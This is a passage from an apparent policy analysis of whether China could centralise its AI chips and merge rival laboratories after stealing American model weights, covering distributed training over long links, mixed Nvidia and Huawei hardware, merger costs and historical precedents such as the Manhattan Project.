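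The merger may also come late. Suppose Beijing started in January 2027 and, as in the scenario, sent 80% of new chips to one site. With the country's compute doubling every year, the site would hold about 23% of the total after six months and 40% after twelve. The project would therefore lack a large pool for most of 2027 unless Beijing also took chips that companies were already using.

### Whether stolen weights would push towards pooling

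None of the forecasts above covers the case in which Beijing already has a stolen American model. Beijing would probably want first to keep the theft secret. If the United States found out, it could tighten security before China stole anything else, retaliate, and cut Chinese companies off from chips and customers abroad.

The weights would be safer if fewer organisations had them. Suppose, for illustration, that each company holding a copy had a 10% chance of letting the secret out within a year. If six companies had copies and acted independently, the chance of a leak would be 47%. The real risk could also be considerable, because Chinese AI companies constantly hire one another's staff. An intelligence agency would therefore be more likely to give the model to one trusted group than to every laboratory in the country.

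That group would then be short of chips. It could not safely put the weights in rented data centres abroad, and it would be reluctant to run the model on a rival's servers at home, because the rival's engineers might copy it. The state would have to find more chips that the group itself could control, by taking them from other companies or giving the group first claim on new ones.

Secrecy therefore favours concentrating chips without merging the companies. Bringing in hundreds of researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot would multiply the number of people who knew about the theft, whereas companies could give up chips without being told why. The state-held champion that ChinaTalk describes works much like this. Rivals sign over compute, but only vetted staff work on the secret models.

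This argument weakens once the victim learns of the theft, and Dean expected the American government to discover the theft described in *AI 2027* within a month. Beijing would then no longer need to hide the theft and could recruit more openly, although it would still have to protect the model from sabotage and other thieves. But companies with large businesses abroad might resist joining, because any company known to be using stolen weights could face American sanctions. DeepSeek's investors might object for the same reason.

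Theft would also affect several of the triggers on the Cairo Review's list. Officials with a copy of the best American model could test for themselves whether it had crossed a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on company executives, whose advice Lily thought could be self-interested. The companies' dependence on foreign data centres would look like a bigger problem. There is no historical case to check against, but on balance, holding stolen weights would make some form of pooling considerably more likely than it looked in December 2026. The most likely form is a single favoured developer with extra chips.

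### Signs of a turn

Some of the obvious warning signs of a merger are already present, so they would reveal little. Beijing restricts researchers' travel, state-backed investors own part of DeepSeek, and officials discuss limits on the best models. A Chinese laboratory might also stop publishing its weights for commercial reasons, and Jordan pointed out that some had begun to do so. At the Shanghai conference in July, laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, so a change in what they say would be stronger evidence than a single closed release.

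Changes in who controls the chips would be stronger evidence. Several large cloud companies might ration capacity at once without a rise in demand to explain it. DeepSeek might suddenly have far more compute than its known purchases explain, or stop bidding for servers while they were still scarce. A law letting officials assign private computing capacity in the name of national security would also be stronger evidence than another official speech about AI.

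Changes in DeepSeek's ownership would also help show whether Beijing was merging its AI companies, because they could be compared with the 2026 funding rounds. Beijing could, for example, give state investors votes, take a golden share or call off the company's stock market listing. Another sign would be a group of well-known researchers leaving competing companies within a few weeks and publishing nothing afterwards.

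A project that took only new chips from Huawei would be the hardest to spot. No company would lose capacity it already had, and companies waiting for deliveries would know only that their orders were late.

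## Whether scattered and mixed chips can work as one project

If Beijing took control of its companies' chips, the project would inherit data centres in dozens of cities, with several generations of Nvidia chips, Huawei chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Both the distance between sites and the mixture of chips affect *e*, the efficiency factor in the parity formula. Distance lowers it less than one might expect. The mixture matters more, and the effect on efficiency depends heavily on whether the project is training a model or running one.

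### The national computing network

China is already connecting its data centres under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Its eastern cities have most of the customers, while its western regions have cheap land and electricity. Hanso (2025) describes the programme as China's fourth national transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas. The programme's eight regional hubs contain ten clusters of large data centres. More than 70 dedicated links join the hubs to other important regions, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), and over 200 providers sell capacity to more than 10,000 businesses through a national platform.

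A more ambitious plan became public in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, relays a Bloomberg report that the government is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on AI data centres over five years and link the country's scattered data centres into one grid by 2028. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the total China might have at home by the end of 2026.

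Official spending figures are larger but cover other things. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises. Whoever pays for a data centre usually decides what runs in it, so much of this money could enlarge the network without giving a government project any more chips.

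Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, gave a slower timetable in July. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), he said that a live national database already covered about 70% of the country's computing resources. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first within companies or between cooperating firms. Moving work freely among providers, without users knowing where it runs, could take one or two decades.

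The live database is a shared register, the loosest of the three degrees of pooling. Officials can use it to see the chips but not to assign them work. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the monitoring system at Gao's laboratory, which tracks where chips are and how busy they are. By June it covered 1,370 exaflops, or roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the figure is for 16-bit calculations. In September the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

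Coordinating tasks among selected firms would be a limited form of central allocation, which the seamless network would extend to everyone. Gao's timetable doesn't include moving the chips to one site.

A government in a hurry could probably move faster than this. Gao's network has to match thousands of customers with strangers' machines and schedule the work automatically, whereas a national project would be one customer with the authority to take over whole buildings. Even without that authority, Anthropic needed only a contract to rent an entire data centre from xAI. The register would still help officials decide which buildings to take, although the owners of smuggled chips may have kept them out of it.

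### What has to travel between sites

A Chinese standards official told Wang and Wu that large training runs can wait in line for computing power, unlike remote surgery, which needs an immediate response. A training run can therefore be far from its users, but this doesn't mean its chips can be far from each other.

In conventional training, each group of chips works on a different batch of data. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights, and none can begin the next step until the combined result arrives, so one slow link delays every chip. A step might take five seconds, and a very large run might have more than a million steps.

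Most other work needs no such exchange. Copies of a finished model can answer questions independently, and an experiment on a few hundred chips can stay in one building. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is also fairly easy to spread out, because most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Distant chips can do that as long as they regularly receive the latest weights. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with spare chips in a second data centre. When one machine fetched the new weights over the slow link and passed them to its neighbours, a training step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 when every machine fetched its own.

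Suppose the project trains a model with 2 trillion parameters at several sites. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange between sites is 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. Sending that much data takes 32 seconds over a link that carries 1 terabit a second, and about 53 minutes over one that carries 10 gigabits a second.

An experimental Chinese research network falls between these speeds. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* reports that it moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours, or roughly 100 gigabits a second. At that rate, the 4 terabytes would take a little over five minutes.

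The table shows the share of time the chips would spend working if each training step took five seconds and the chips sat idle during every exchange.

| Link between sites | Time for one exchange | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 24 steps | Every 24 steps, at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit a second | 32 seconds | 14% | 79% | 94% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 1.5% | 27% | 60% |
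| 10 gigabits a second | 53 minutes | 0.2% | 4% | 13% |

Conventional training would be hopeless over any of these links. The project would have to exchange less data or build much faster links.

### Exchanging less

The best-known method for exchanging less data is DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the total change to a central computer, which combines the changes and returns the result. The sites can also send the model in pieces, in the background, while training continues. If they send one twenty-fourth of it at every step, the example above needs a link of about 270 gigabits a second, or under 70 if they compress each value to 4 bits. The Chinese telescope test was fast enough for that.

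Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the remaining need for sites to wait for one another. Their central computer allows a short grace period, combines whatever has arrived, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters this way and matched the results of conventional training. One 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for its conventionally trained counterpart.

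The method also loses much less capacity when chips break. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so more than one failed every minute. Eight independent groups of chips kept 88% of their capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken machines and keep running. The simulation used only about a thousand real chips.

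It is less certain how far the sites can compress their updates. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a small network needed about 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of exchanges with little harm. At 5 bits, one optical channel could carry a 2-trillion-parameter update over 1,000 kilometres in about 13 seconds. With 4 bits, small errors built up, and the network's error was 1.8% higher than normal after 40 exchanges and 86% higher after 640. The problem disappeared when Reddy made the central computer apply the same rounded update as the sites. The simulated network had only 22,000 parameters, about 90 million times fewer than the 2-trillion-parameter model, so a government would want a much larger trial before relying on these results.

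Nine billion parameters is also well short of the frontier. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow networks. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with conventional training as models grew. This is encouraging, but the project's most expensive run would depend on that trend continuing.

Epoch AI judges that even training over the ordinary internet is technically feasible at frontier scale. It doubts that the volunteers and start-ups who do this will gather enough chips before 2030, but a government that can requisition chips doesn't have that problem.

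### Building faster links

The alternative is to keep conventional training and lay enough fibre to connect the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange updates after every step. Each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

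A 2-trillion-parameter model would need far less. To finish each exchange in a quarter of a second over the same distance, the sites would need about 140 terabits a second, which three pairs of fibres could carry. A Chinese project with fewer chips would also take longer over each step, leaving more time for the exchange. Light in fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, so distance adds very little delay.

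No one has built anything like the 10-gigawatt design, but developers have trained large models across several sites. According to an OpenAI talk quoted in *SDR-RDMA* (2025), GPT-4.5 had to be trained on several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Epoch AI cites a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Chinese researchers have tried splitting a model across data centres using Huawei chips. In *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025), each data centre handled different layers of the model, and intermediate results passed between them over a fast optical network. Better scheduling cut the chips' idle time by up to about 79%. For example, chips that had been idle 20% of the time could be idle for as little as about 4%.

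Liu Yunjie, the director of a 40-city Chinese computing network, says the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre (Gizmodo, 2025). It seems to be the same network that carried the telescope data, since both span 40 cities and 55,000 kilometres of fibre. The 98% figure means little unless we know the workload. Almost any network could reach it if each site ran its own copies of a model, but conventional training of a large model would fall far short of that at the speed of the telescope test.

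With dedicated fibre or a good version of DiLoCo, a loss of 5% to 10% from distance seems a fair estimate for large training runs. For most other work the loss should be close to zero.

### Mixing chips

Chips of different makes are harder to combine than chips in different places. Each manufacturer supplies its own communication library, the software that moves results between chips during training. *HetCCL* (2026) explains that these libraries don't work together in a single job. The chips can still exchange data, because servers from different makers generally use the same type of network. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) presents a way for the two companies' chips to do this directly, without first copying the data into the servers' main memory.

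In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four designs and got up to 16% better performance than when they trained on one design at a time. Mixing can help because the designs have different strengths. One chip might have 96 gigabytes of memory but perform only 182 trillion operations a second, while another performs 512 trillion with 32 gigabytes. The H2 software searches for a way to divide the model's layers among the chips that suits each design.

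Tang and colleagues also had to check that the different chips produced matching results, since the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each chip design and compared its error at every step with its error on an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%. That is small, but 300 steps is very short compared with a full training run.

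Exchanging less data could make it easier to mix chips, because each site could use only one kind and send only changes to the weights. Douillard and colleagues tried this with two generations of Google's own chips. The slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation in speed. The resulting model did as well as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest, and the chips no longer spent 16% of their time waiting. But both generations run Google's software, so the test was much easier than combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would be.

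Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds little public evidence of anyone training a single large model across several manufacturers' chips. A national project may not need to, since it could use large, uniform clusters for its main training runs and the remaining chips for experiments, testing and running copies of the model.

Such clusters already exist in China. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks this is technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat activates only about 3% of its parameters at a time, so training it took much less compute than training a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. It also performs worse than the leading models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their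 Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

Cunningham also provides the best basis for estimating *e*. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of Huawei's 950DT, but Cunningham's model suggests that it does eight to ten times as much training, because Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. H100-equivalents already account for the fivefold difference, so the remaining gap means that an H100-equivalent of Huawei chips does only 50% to 63% as much training as one of Nvidia chips.

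The comparison reverses for running models. The GB300 generates text only about three times as fast as the 950DT, because that work depends more on memory speed. An H100-equivalent of Huawei chips therefore runs a model 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as an H100-equivalent of Nvidia chips.

These figures are modelled, and the training figure may underrate Huawei's chips. Huawei's best-documented large training run, on about 6,000 chips, put 30% of their theoretical computing power into useful calculations. Epoch AI assumes the same share for Nvidia chips in its 10-gigawatt design.

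### Whether half of China's compute is out of reach

Kokotajlo and colleagues keep about half of China's compute out of the national collective at first, mainly because they think it is too busy or too dispersed. Neither reason is very convincing as a technical limit.

By the end of March 2026, the eight national hubs held more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to Wang and Wu. This suggests that few chips are at remote sites and that most are in places the state is already connecting with fast links. But each hub is a region with many owners and buildings, so the figure doesn't show that 80% of the chips are in large clusters.

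A cluster far too small to train a frontier model could still run quite a few automated researchers. The weights of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 32 Huawei 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes each. Huawei sells these chips in units of 384, so one unit could hold about ten copies of the model, with some memory left for their work.

The chips are probably not that busy either. ChinaTalk estimates that China's AI services needed less than a quarter of them at the end of 2025. Some of the rest have to stay free for peak demand, but a project could borrow those chips at other times.

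Douillard and colleagues tested this kind of borrowing by imitating a daily cycle in which extra chips become available at quiet times. When capacity periodically rose to four times its usual level, their method took 62% of the normal training time, about the best possible given how often the extra chips were available. Conventional training took 80%. With smaller amounts of borrowed capacity, conventional training was slower than with no extra chips, because adding and removing them wasted so much time.

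If a Chinese project got only half of the country's compute, the more likely reason would be that companies had kept the rest for their customers. Beijing could remove that limit by paying the companies or ordering them to hand over the compute. The main exception is old chips, some of which are so weak that the staff and electricity they need would be better used elsewhere.

### Whether a stolen model could repair the software in a month

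Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the stolen Agent-2 to fix most of DeepCent's software problems within about a month because they think the task mostly takes effort and testing. No published experiment has tested this directly.

Much of this software work suits AI models. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs, poorly documented and unstable. Tang and colleagues used a library of more than 300 standard operations to make four chip designs interchangeable, and each operation has to give consistent results on every chip. Because each operation has a clear right answer, thousands of copies of a good coding model could write and test them at the same time.

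The first task would be to get the stolen model running on Huawei chips, and Chinese engineers have done something similar before. DeepSeek trains its models in a number format that the 910C doesn't support, so it converts the weights to a different 8-bit format to run them on that chip. A month seems a reasonable estimate for getting the stolen model running, though it might take less.

In large training runs, however, some faults appear only after thousands of chips have worked together for days. Extra AI engineers can't shorten those tests because each test occupies the cluster. If a run like LongCat's takes 33 days, DeepCent couldn't complete one full-length run within the month. Meituan's engineers also raised training speed by about 30% through how they wired the cluster, and a coding model can't do that physical work.

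Anthropic's engineers needed years to do similar work for three types of chip. An AI workforce should be faster, but several months is a safer guess than one month for getting large-scale training to run efficiently. That delay matters in *AI 2027*, where the contest lasts less than a year after the theft.

### Power and the cost of moving

China has enough electricity for all its AI chips. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, China's 3.2 million H100-equivalents would need about 6.7 gigawatts. China Daily reports that China Mobile alone has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, though it may not have built them all. Aschenbrenner's comparison of Chinese and American generating capacity supports the same conclusion.

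The electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. With chips like Horinger's, the 2 million H100-equivalents in the Centralized Development Zone of *AI 2027* would need about 4.2 gigawatts, roughly twice the scenario's figure. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily, so a year's supply would cost about $1.8 billion, compared with about $158 billion for the zone itself at Horinger's prices.

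Delivering 4 gigawatts to one place is harder than finding 4 gigawatts nationally. Epoch AI notes that even the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and that utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. China has built high-voltage direct-current lines, and some lines of this type carry more than 10 gigawatts. The state owns China's grid companies, so Beijing could also move the project to the front of the queue. Building next to a large power plant, as DeepCent does at Tianwan, would reduce the need for new lines.

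The pace in *AI 2027* still looks far too fast. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and the scenario's zone is 14 times that size a year earlier.

Moving existing chips to a new site would make little sense. At the American price of about $12 million per megawatt, a 4.2-gigawatt building would cost around $50 billion, excluding chips. Chinese construction may be cheaper, but the fibre network in Epoch AI's design costs less than a hundredth of the American figure and could carry much more data than the project needs.

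The lost time would be worse. If 2 million H100-equivalents stood idle for six months during the move, the project would lose 1 million H100-equivalent-years of work. If it left the chips where they were and lost 10% of their output because of the distance between them, it would take five years to lose as much, which is longer than most AI chips stay competitive.

So a sensible government would send only new chips to the central site, as in *AI 2027*. It might still move some existing chips to keep the project secret, since one guarded compound is easier to protect than forty buildings staffed by other companies.

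### A range for the efficiency factor

The value of *e* depends on how the project divides its work. Suppose it gives 20% of its compute to its largest training runs, 40% to experiments, and 40% to running copies of models that do research and generate training data. Cunningham puts the final training run at a fifth or less of the total, and the other two shares are guesses. Suppose also that half of the pooled compute comes from Nvidia chips and half from Chinese ones, which roughly matches Epoch AI's counts, where smuggled chips and H20s alone made up 46% of the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

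| Work | Share of compute | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 20% | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Experiments | 40% | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Running copies | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Whole project | 100% | 0.63 | 0.94 |

For the largest training runs, the low estimate assumes that the project uses only Chinese chips, which do half as much training per H100-equivalent as Nvidia's, and loses another 10% because the chips are far apart. The high estimate assumes an even mixture of Chinese and Nvidia chips and the same loss from distance. Experiments can stay within one building, so they avoid that loss.

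Copies of a model should run about 1.3 times as fast per H100-equivalent on Huawei's chips as on the American developer's, because Huawei's chips have relatively fast memory. The high estimate is slightly lower than this to allow for idle time and awkward cluster sizes, and the low estimate is more than a third lower.

On these assumptions *e* lies between about 0.6 and 0.95, and 0.8 is a reasonable single guess. *e* would be lower just after the theft. If only the Nvidia half of the pool could run the stolen model at first, *e* for that work would start at about 0.5 and rise as engineers adapted the model to Chinese chips. If 80% of the project's chips were eventually Chinese, as the 2 trillion yuan plan implies, the project would become better at running models and worse at training them.

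Allowing for *e*, a pool with 75% of the chips inside China would have the equivalent of 29% to 43% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2026, rather than 46%. Under Greenblatt's formula, with equally good human researchers, its research would move at 57% to 68% of OpenAI's pace, rather than 70%. Using scattered and mixed chips would therefore slow the project by up to 13 percentage points, compared with 30 points from having less compute than OpenAI.

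## Whether merging rival laboratories would speed research or slow it

Beijing could give a favoured developer its rivals' data centres and leave the rivals' researchers where they are, so merging the laboratories is worthwhile only if it brings some benefit beyond the extra compute. Before a theft, that benefit could be large. A stolen model good enough to do research would remove much of it, because the project would then have plenty of research labour and too few chips. The project would still benefit from a few exceptional researchers.

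### What a merger gains

Suppose six companies each have 100,000 H100-equivalents and use a fifth of them for their largest training runs. Working separately, they train six similar models on 20,000 each. If they merged, they could train one model on 120,000, or train it on 60,000 and use the other 60,000 for experiments. They could also run larger experiments. A test that needs 50,000 H100-equivalents would take half of one company's compute but only about 8% of the merged laboratory's.

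The researchers would also share their training data and stop repeating one another's failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. This gain may be modest, because rivals already learn a lot from each other. The AI Futures Project points out that companies study competitors' models and papers, hire away their best researchers and question them about technical secrets. It thinks this is why the big American and Chinese companies are all within about a year of each other. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their weights, so they would learn more from a merger if they had become secretive beforehand.

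Giving one team all the compute has limits too. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, guess that a company's best team would work only about 1.5 times as fast with all the company's compute as with a fifth of it. Much of the compute would sit idle while people wrote code for the next experiment. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, they think the team could work about five times as fast. A stolen model would therefore make concentrated compute more useful, but a favoured developer could get this benefit without employing its rivals' staff.

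### What a merger loses

China's AI companies are pursuing different approaches. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a central government that has not settled on one. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu expect to reach AGI by scaling up language models, while other Chinese researchers think AI has to learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. Provinces also try out different policies and copy the ones that work. A merged laboratory could keep several approaches going, but one set of managers would decide which ones got chips, and no rival laboratory could prove them wrong.

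Nobody has measured how much rivalry speeds up Chinese AI research. Rivalry pushes companies to release better models quickly, but the price cuts it causes leave them less money for research. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reports that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks China has plenty of talented people but too few who take risks. A single state laboratory would probably worsen that shortage, because a researcher whose unusual idea was turned down could not take it to a competitor.

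Some staff would leave. The AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if a government isolates them on a military base and bans their phones. Researchers also leave rich private companies that don't confine them or take their passports. In July 2026 one of ChinaTalk's writers remarked, surely with some exaggeration, that all the good people at Qwen, Alibaba's model team, had quit. The state could forbid resignations, but it would have much more trouble getting good ideas from resentful researchers.

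A merger also takes time. Teams have to agree on shared code, choose which projects to drop and find out who is in charge, while security officers vet everyone. If this lasts *m* months, during which research runs at a fraction *s* of its normal pace, and the merged laboratory is then faster by a fraction *g*, the time it needs to make up the lost work is

$$t = \frac{m(1-s)}{g}$$

Four months at half pace costs two months of research. The table shows when the merger would break even.

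| Gain in pace after the merger | Time to make up the lost work | Time from the start of the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months |

In *AI 2027*, the contest lasts less than a year after the theft, so a merger begun in response would need to speed up research by more than 25% to be worthwhile. A merger that began before the theft, as DeepCent's does, could already be past most of the disruption.

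### Why the AI Futures Project puts compute before talent

Many readers of *AI 2027* objected that China's large supply of talented people could make up for its shortage of chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress speeds up only 25-fold when AI gives a company about a thousand times as much research labour, all as good as the best human researchers, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The project replied that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

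Kokotajlo and Lifland explain where the 25 comes from. They start with a company's existing researchers and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times as fast |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | another 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best | another 2.5 times |
| The AI researchers think alike | multiplied by 0.25 to 0.95 |
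| All four together | 26 times as fast, with a 90% range of 8 to 139 |

A limited supply of chips reduces the benefit of faster researchers. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts their productivity per hour of thinking to 22% of normal, so overall they progress about 7 times as fast as normal (22% of 30).

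The evidence for that 22% is thin. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research uses more compute, then extrapolated to a thirtieth. Greenblatt's formula gives 35% for a tenth of the compute, which is reassuringly close to their 40%. A separate survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies led to a 24-fold overall speed-up after large adjustments. A third method gave a 417-fold speed-up, but Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside mainly because it felt too high.

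The conclusion about China's talent is also too strong. If 30 times as many researchers triple the pace of research, and each doubling of staff raises the pace by the same percentage, twice as many would raise it by about 25% and four times as many by about 56%. Either gain would be useful, but neither would make up for having a fifth of the compute, which roughly halves the pace under Greenblatt's formula. The AI Futures Project also cites OpenAI, which spends six times as much on compute as on labour. This is weak evidence, because a company that can't find more top researchers to hire might spend more on chips instead.

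The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the same trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating how easily research labour can replace compute. The two were good substitutes in their main model, but labour could hardly replace compute in another model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. The data were too limited to settle which model is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still called the evidence mixed more than a year later.

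Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes a good argument against a strict limit, noting that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. But researchers discovered those algorithms while their supply of compute was growing rapidly, so we can't tell from this history how much they would have found without the extra chips.

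### What changes when the stolen model does the research

Before a theft, merging laboratories could speed up research about as much as pooling their chips. Combining the staff of six equal laboratories would make research 1.8 times as fast at Kokotajlo and Lifland's rate for extra researchers, or 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula if each person contributed as much as the last. Raising a company's share of China's chips from 10% to 75% would make research 2.5 times as fast.

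A model that could do the work of top researchers would change this comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain, with 10 million H100-equivalents, could use 5% of them to run the equivalent of 50,000 top researchers, each working 30 times as fast as a human. At the same ratio, a Chinese company with 320,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the country's likely total at the end of 2026, could run the equivalent of 1,600 such researchers. A few hundred people from rival laboratories would add almost nothing to that workforce.

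The chips would become more valuable at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI researchers as separate limits on progress, and a thief is short of both. If labour can't replace compute at all, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company with 6% of OpenAI's compute would do research at about 6% of OpenAI's pace, and a pool with 46% would do it at about 46%. Pooling the chips would make research 7.5 times as fast, and merging the staff would add nothing. The thief can't make up the difference with AI labour, because the victim has the stolen model too.

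People would still matter if they were better than the model at choosing experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, calls this skill research taste. In the revised model, better automated coding helps less and less as chips for experiments run short, and the fastest progress comes mainly from better taste. To gauge how much taste varies, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their answers suggested that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers. Better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25.

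Models may not yet have enough of this skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. But safety proposals are unusually hard to judge, and a model may do much better when it can measure an experiment's results.

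The strongest reason to move people is therefore to let the few with the best research taste direct the whole project's experiments. They would also bring different ways of thinking to a workforce of copies of one model. A favoured developer might need to recruit only a few dozen people for this, which would avoid most of the disruption of a full merger.

### Bombs, satellites and chip funds

Governments have merged scattered research teams before, most famously to build nuclear weapons. China's state chip funds show that a national effort can turn out differently when the technology keeps changing.

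| Programme | Dates | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | About $2 billion and 130,000 people at its peak | First atomic bomb, July 1945 |
| Soviet bomb project | 1943–1949 | Several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners | Copy of an American bomb, August 1949 |
| "Two Bombs, One Satellite" | 1955–1970 | About 900 Chinese factories, institutes and universities for the atomic bomb alone | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
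| China's state chip funds | Since 2014 | About 687 billion yuan in three rounds | Some strong companies, but still well behind Taiwan |

The Manhattan Project shows that a merged programme can still pursue several approaches at once. It enriched uranium in three ways while making plutonium in reactors. When its scientists found in 1944 that a gun design wouldn't work with plutonium, they reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a different design and tested it successfully within a year. But the project could back several methods at once because it had first claim on American money and materials. Even with first claim on China's chips, a Chinese AI project would have a much smaller supply than its rival.

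The Soviet atomic bomb project is the closest precedent for a theft followed by national mobilisation. Spies supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to test a copy because it had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium. China would be in a similar position if it stole a model's weights but had too few chips, except that it could start using the model immediately on the chips it had.

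"Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, succeeded even after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960. It relied heavily on scientists who had studied overseas, including 21 of the 23 whom Beijing honoured for the work in 1999. ChinaTalk notes that some of the researchers could not talk publicly about their work until decades later. This precedent gives some support to the idea that Beijing could run a secret AI project with scientists trained in the West, but the earlier scientists had no private companies competing to hire them.

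China's chip funds helped build SMIC and several memory makers, but TSMC kept improving and export controls cut off the best equipment. Beijing's 2015 industrial plan called for Chinese factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for chips by 2020, but they met only about 16%. Investigators detained the head of the main fund in 2022 in a corruption inquiry. The funds also invested in separate companies rather than merging them, so their record is better evidence about state funding than about mergers.

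A bomb programme is finished when the bomb works, and a country that gets there second still has a bomb. An AI project that matches the stolen model a year later may be two generations behind the victim. The early work after a theft resembles a bomb programme because it has a fixed goal, which is to get a known model to run well on Chinese chips. A merged team should be good at that. Building a better successor requires new ideas, and the bomb programmes are a much poorer guide to that work.

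### China's small pool of frontier researchers

Kam (2026) of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that China trains many AI graduates, but that frontier work depends on a much smaller group of experienced people, whom American companies also compete to hire. No reliable public count of this group exists. Because it is so small, a project could quickly gather most of the people it needed, but would suffer badly if a few of them left or lost interest.

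Since the reports in May 2026 that leading researchers needed approval to travel abroad, Beijing has tightened its controls further:

- Investment rules that took effect in July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
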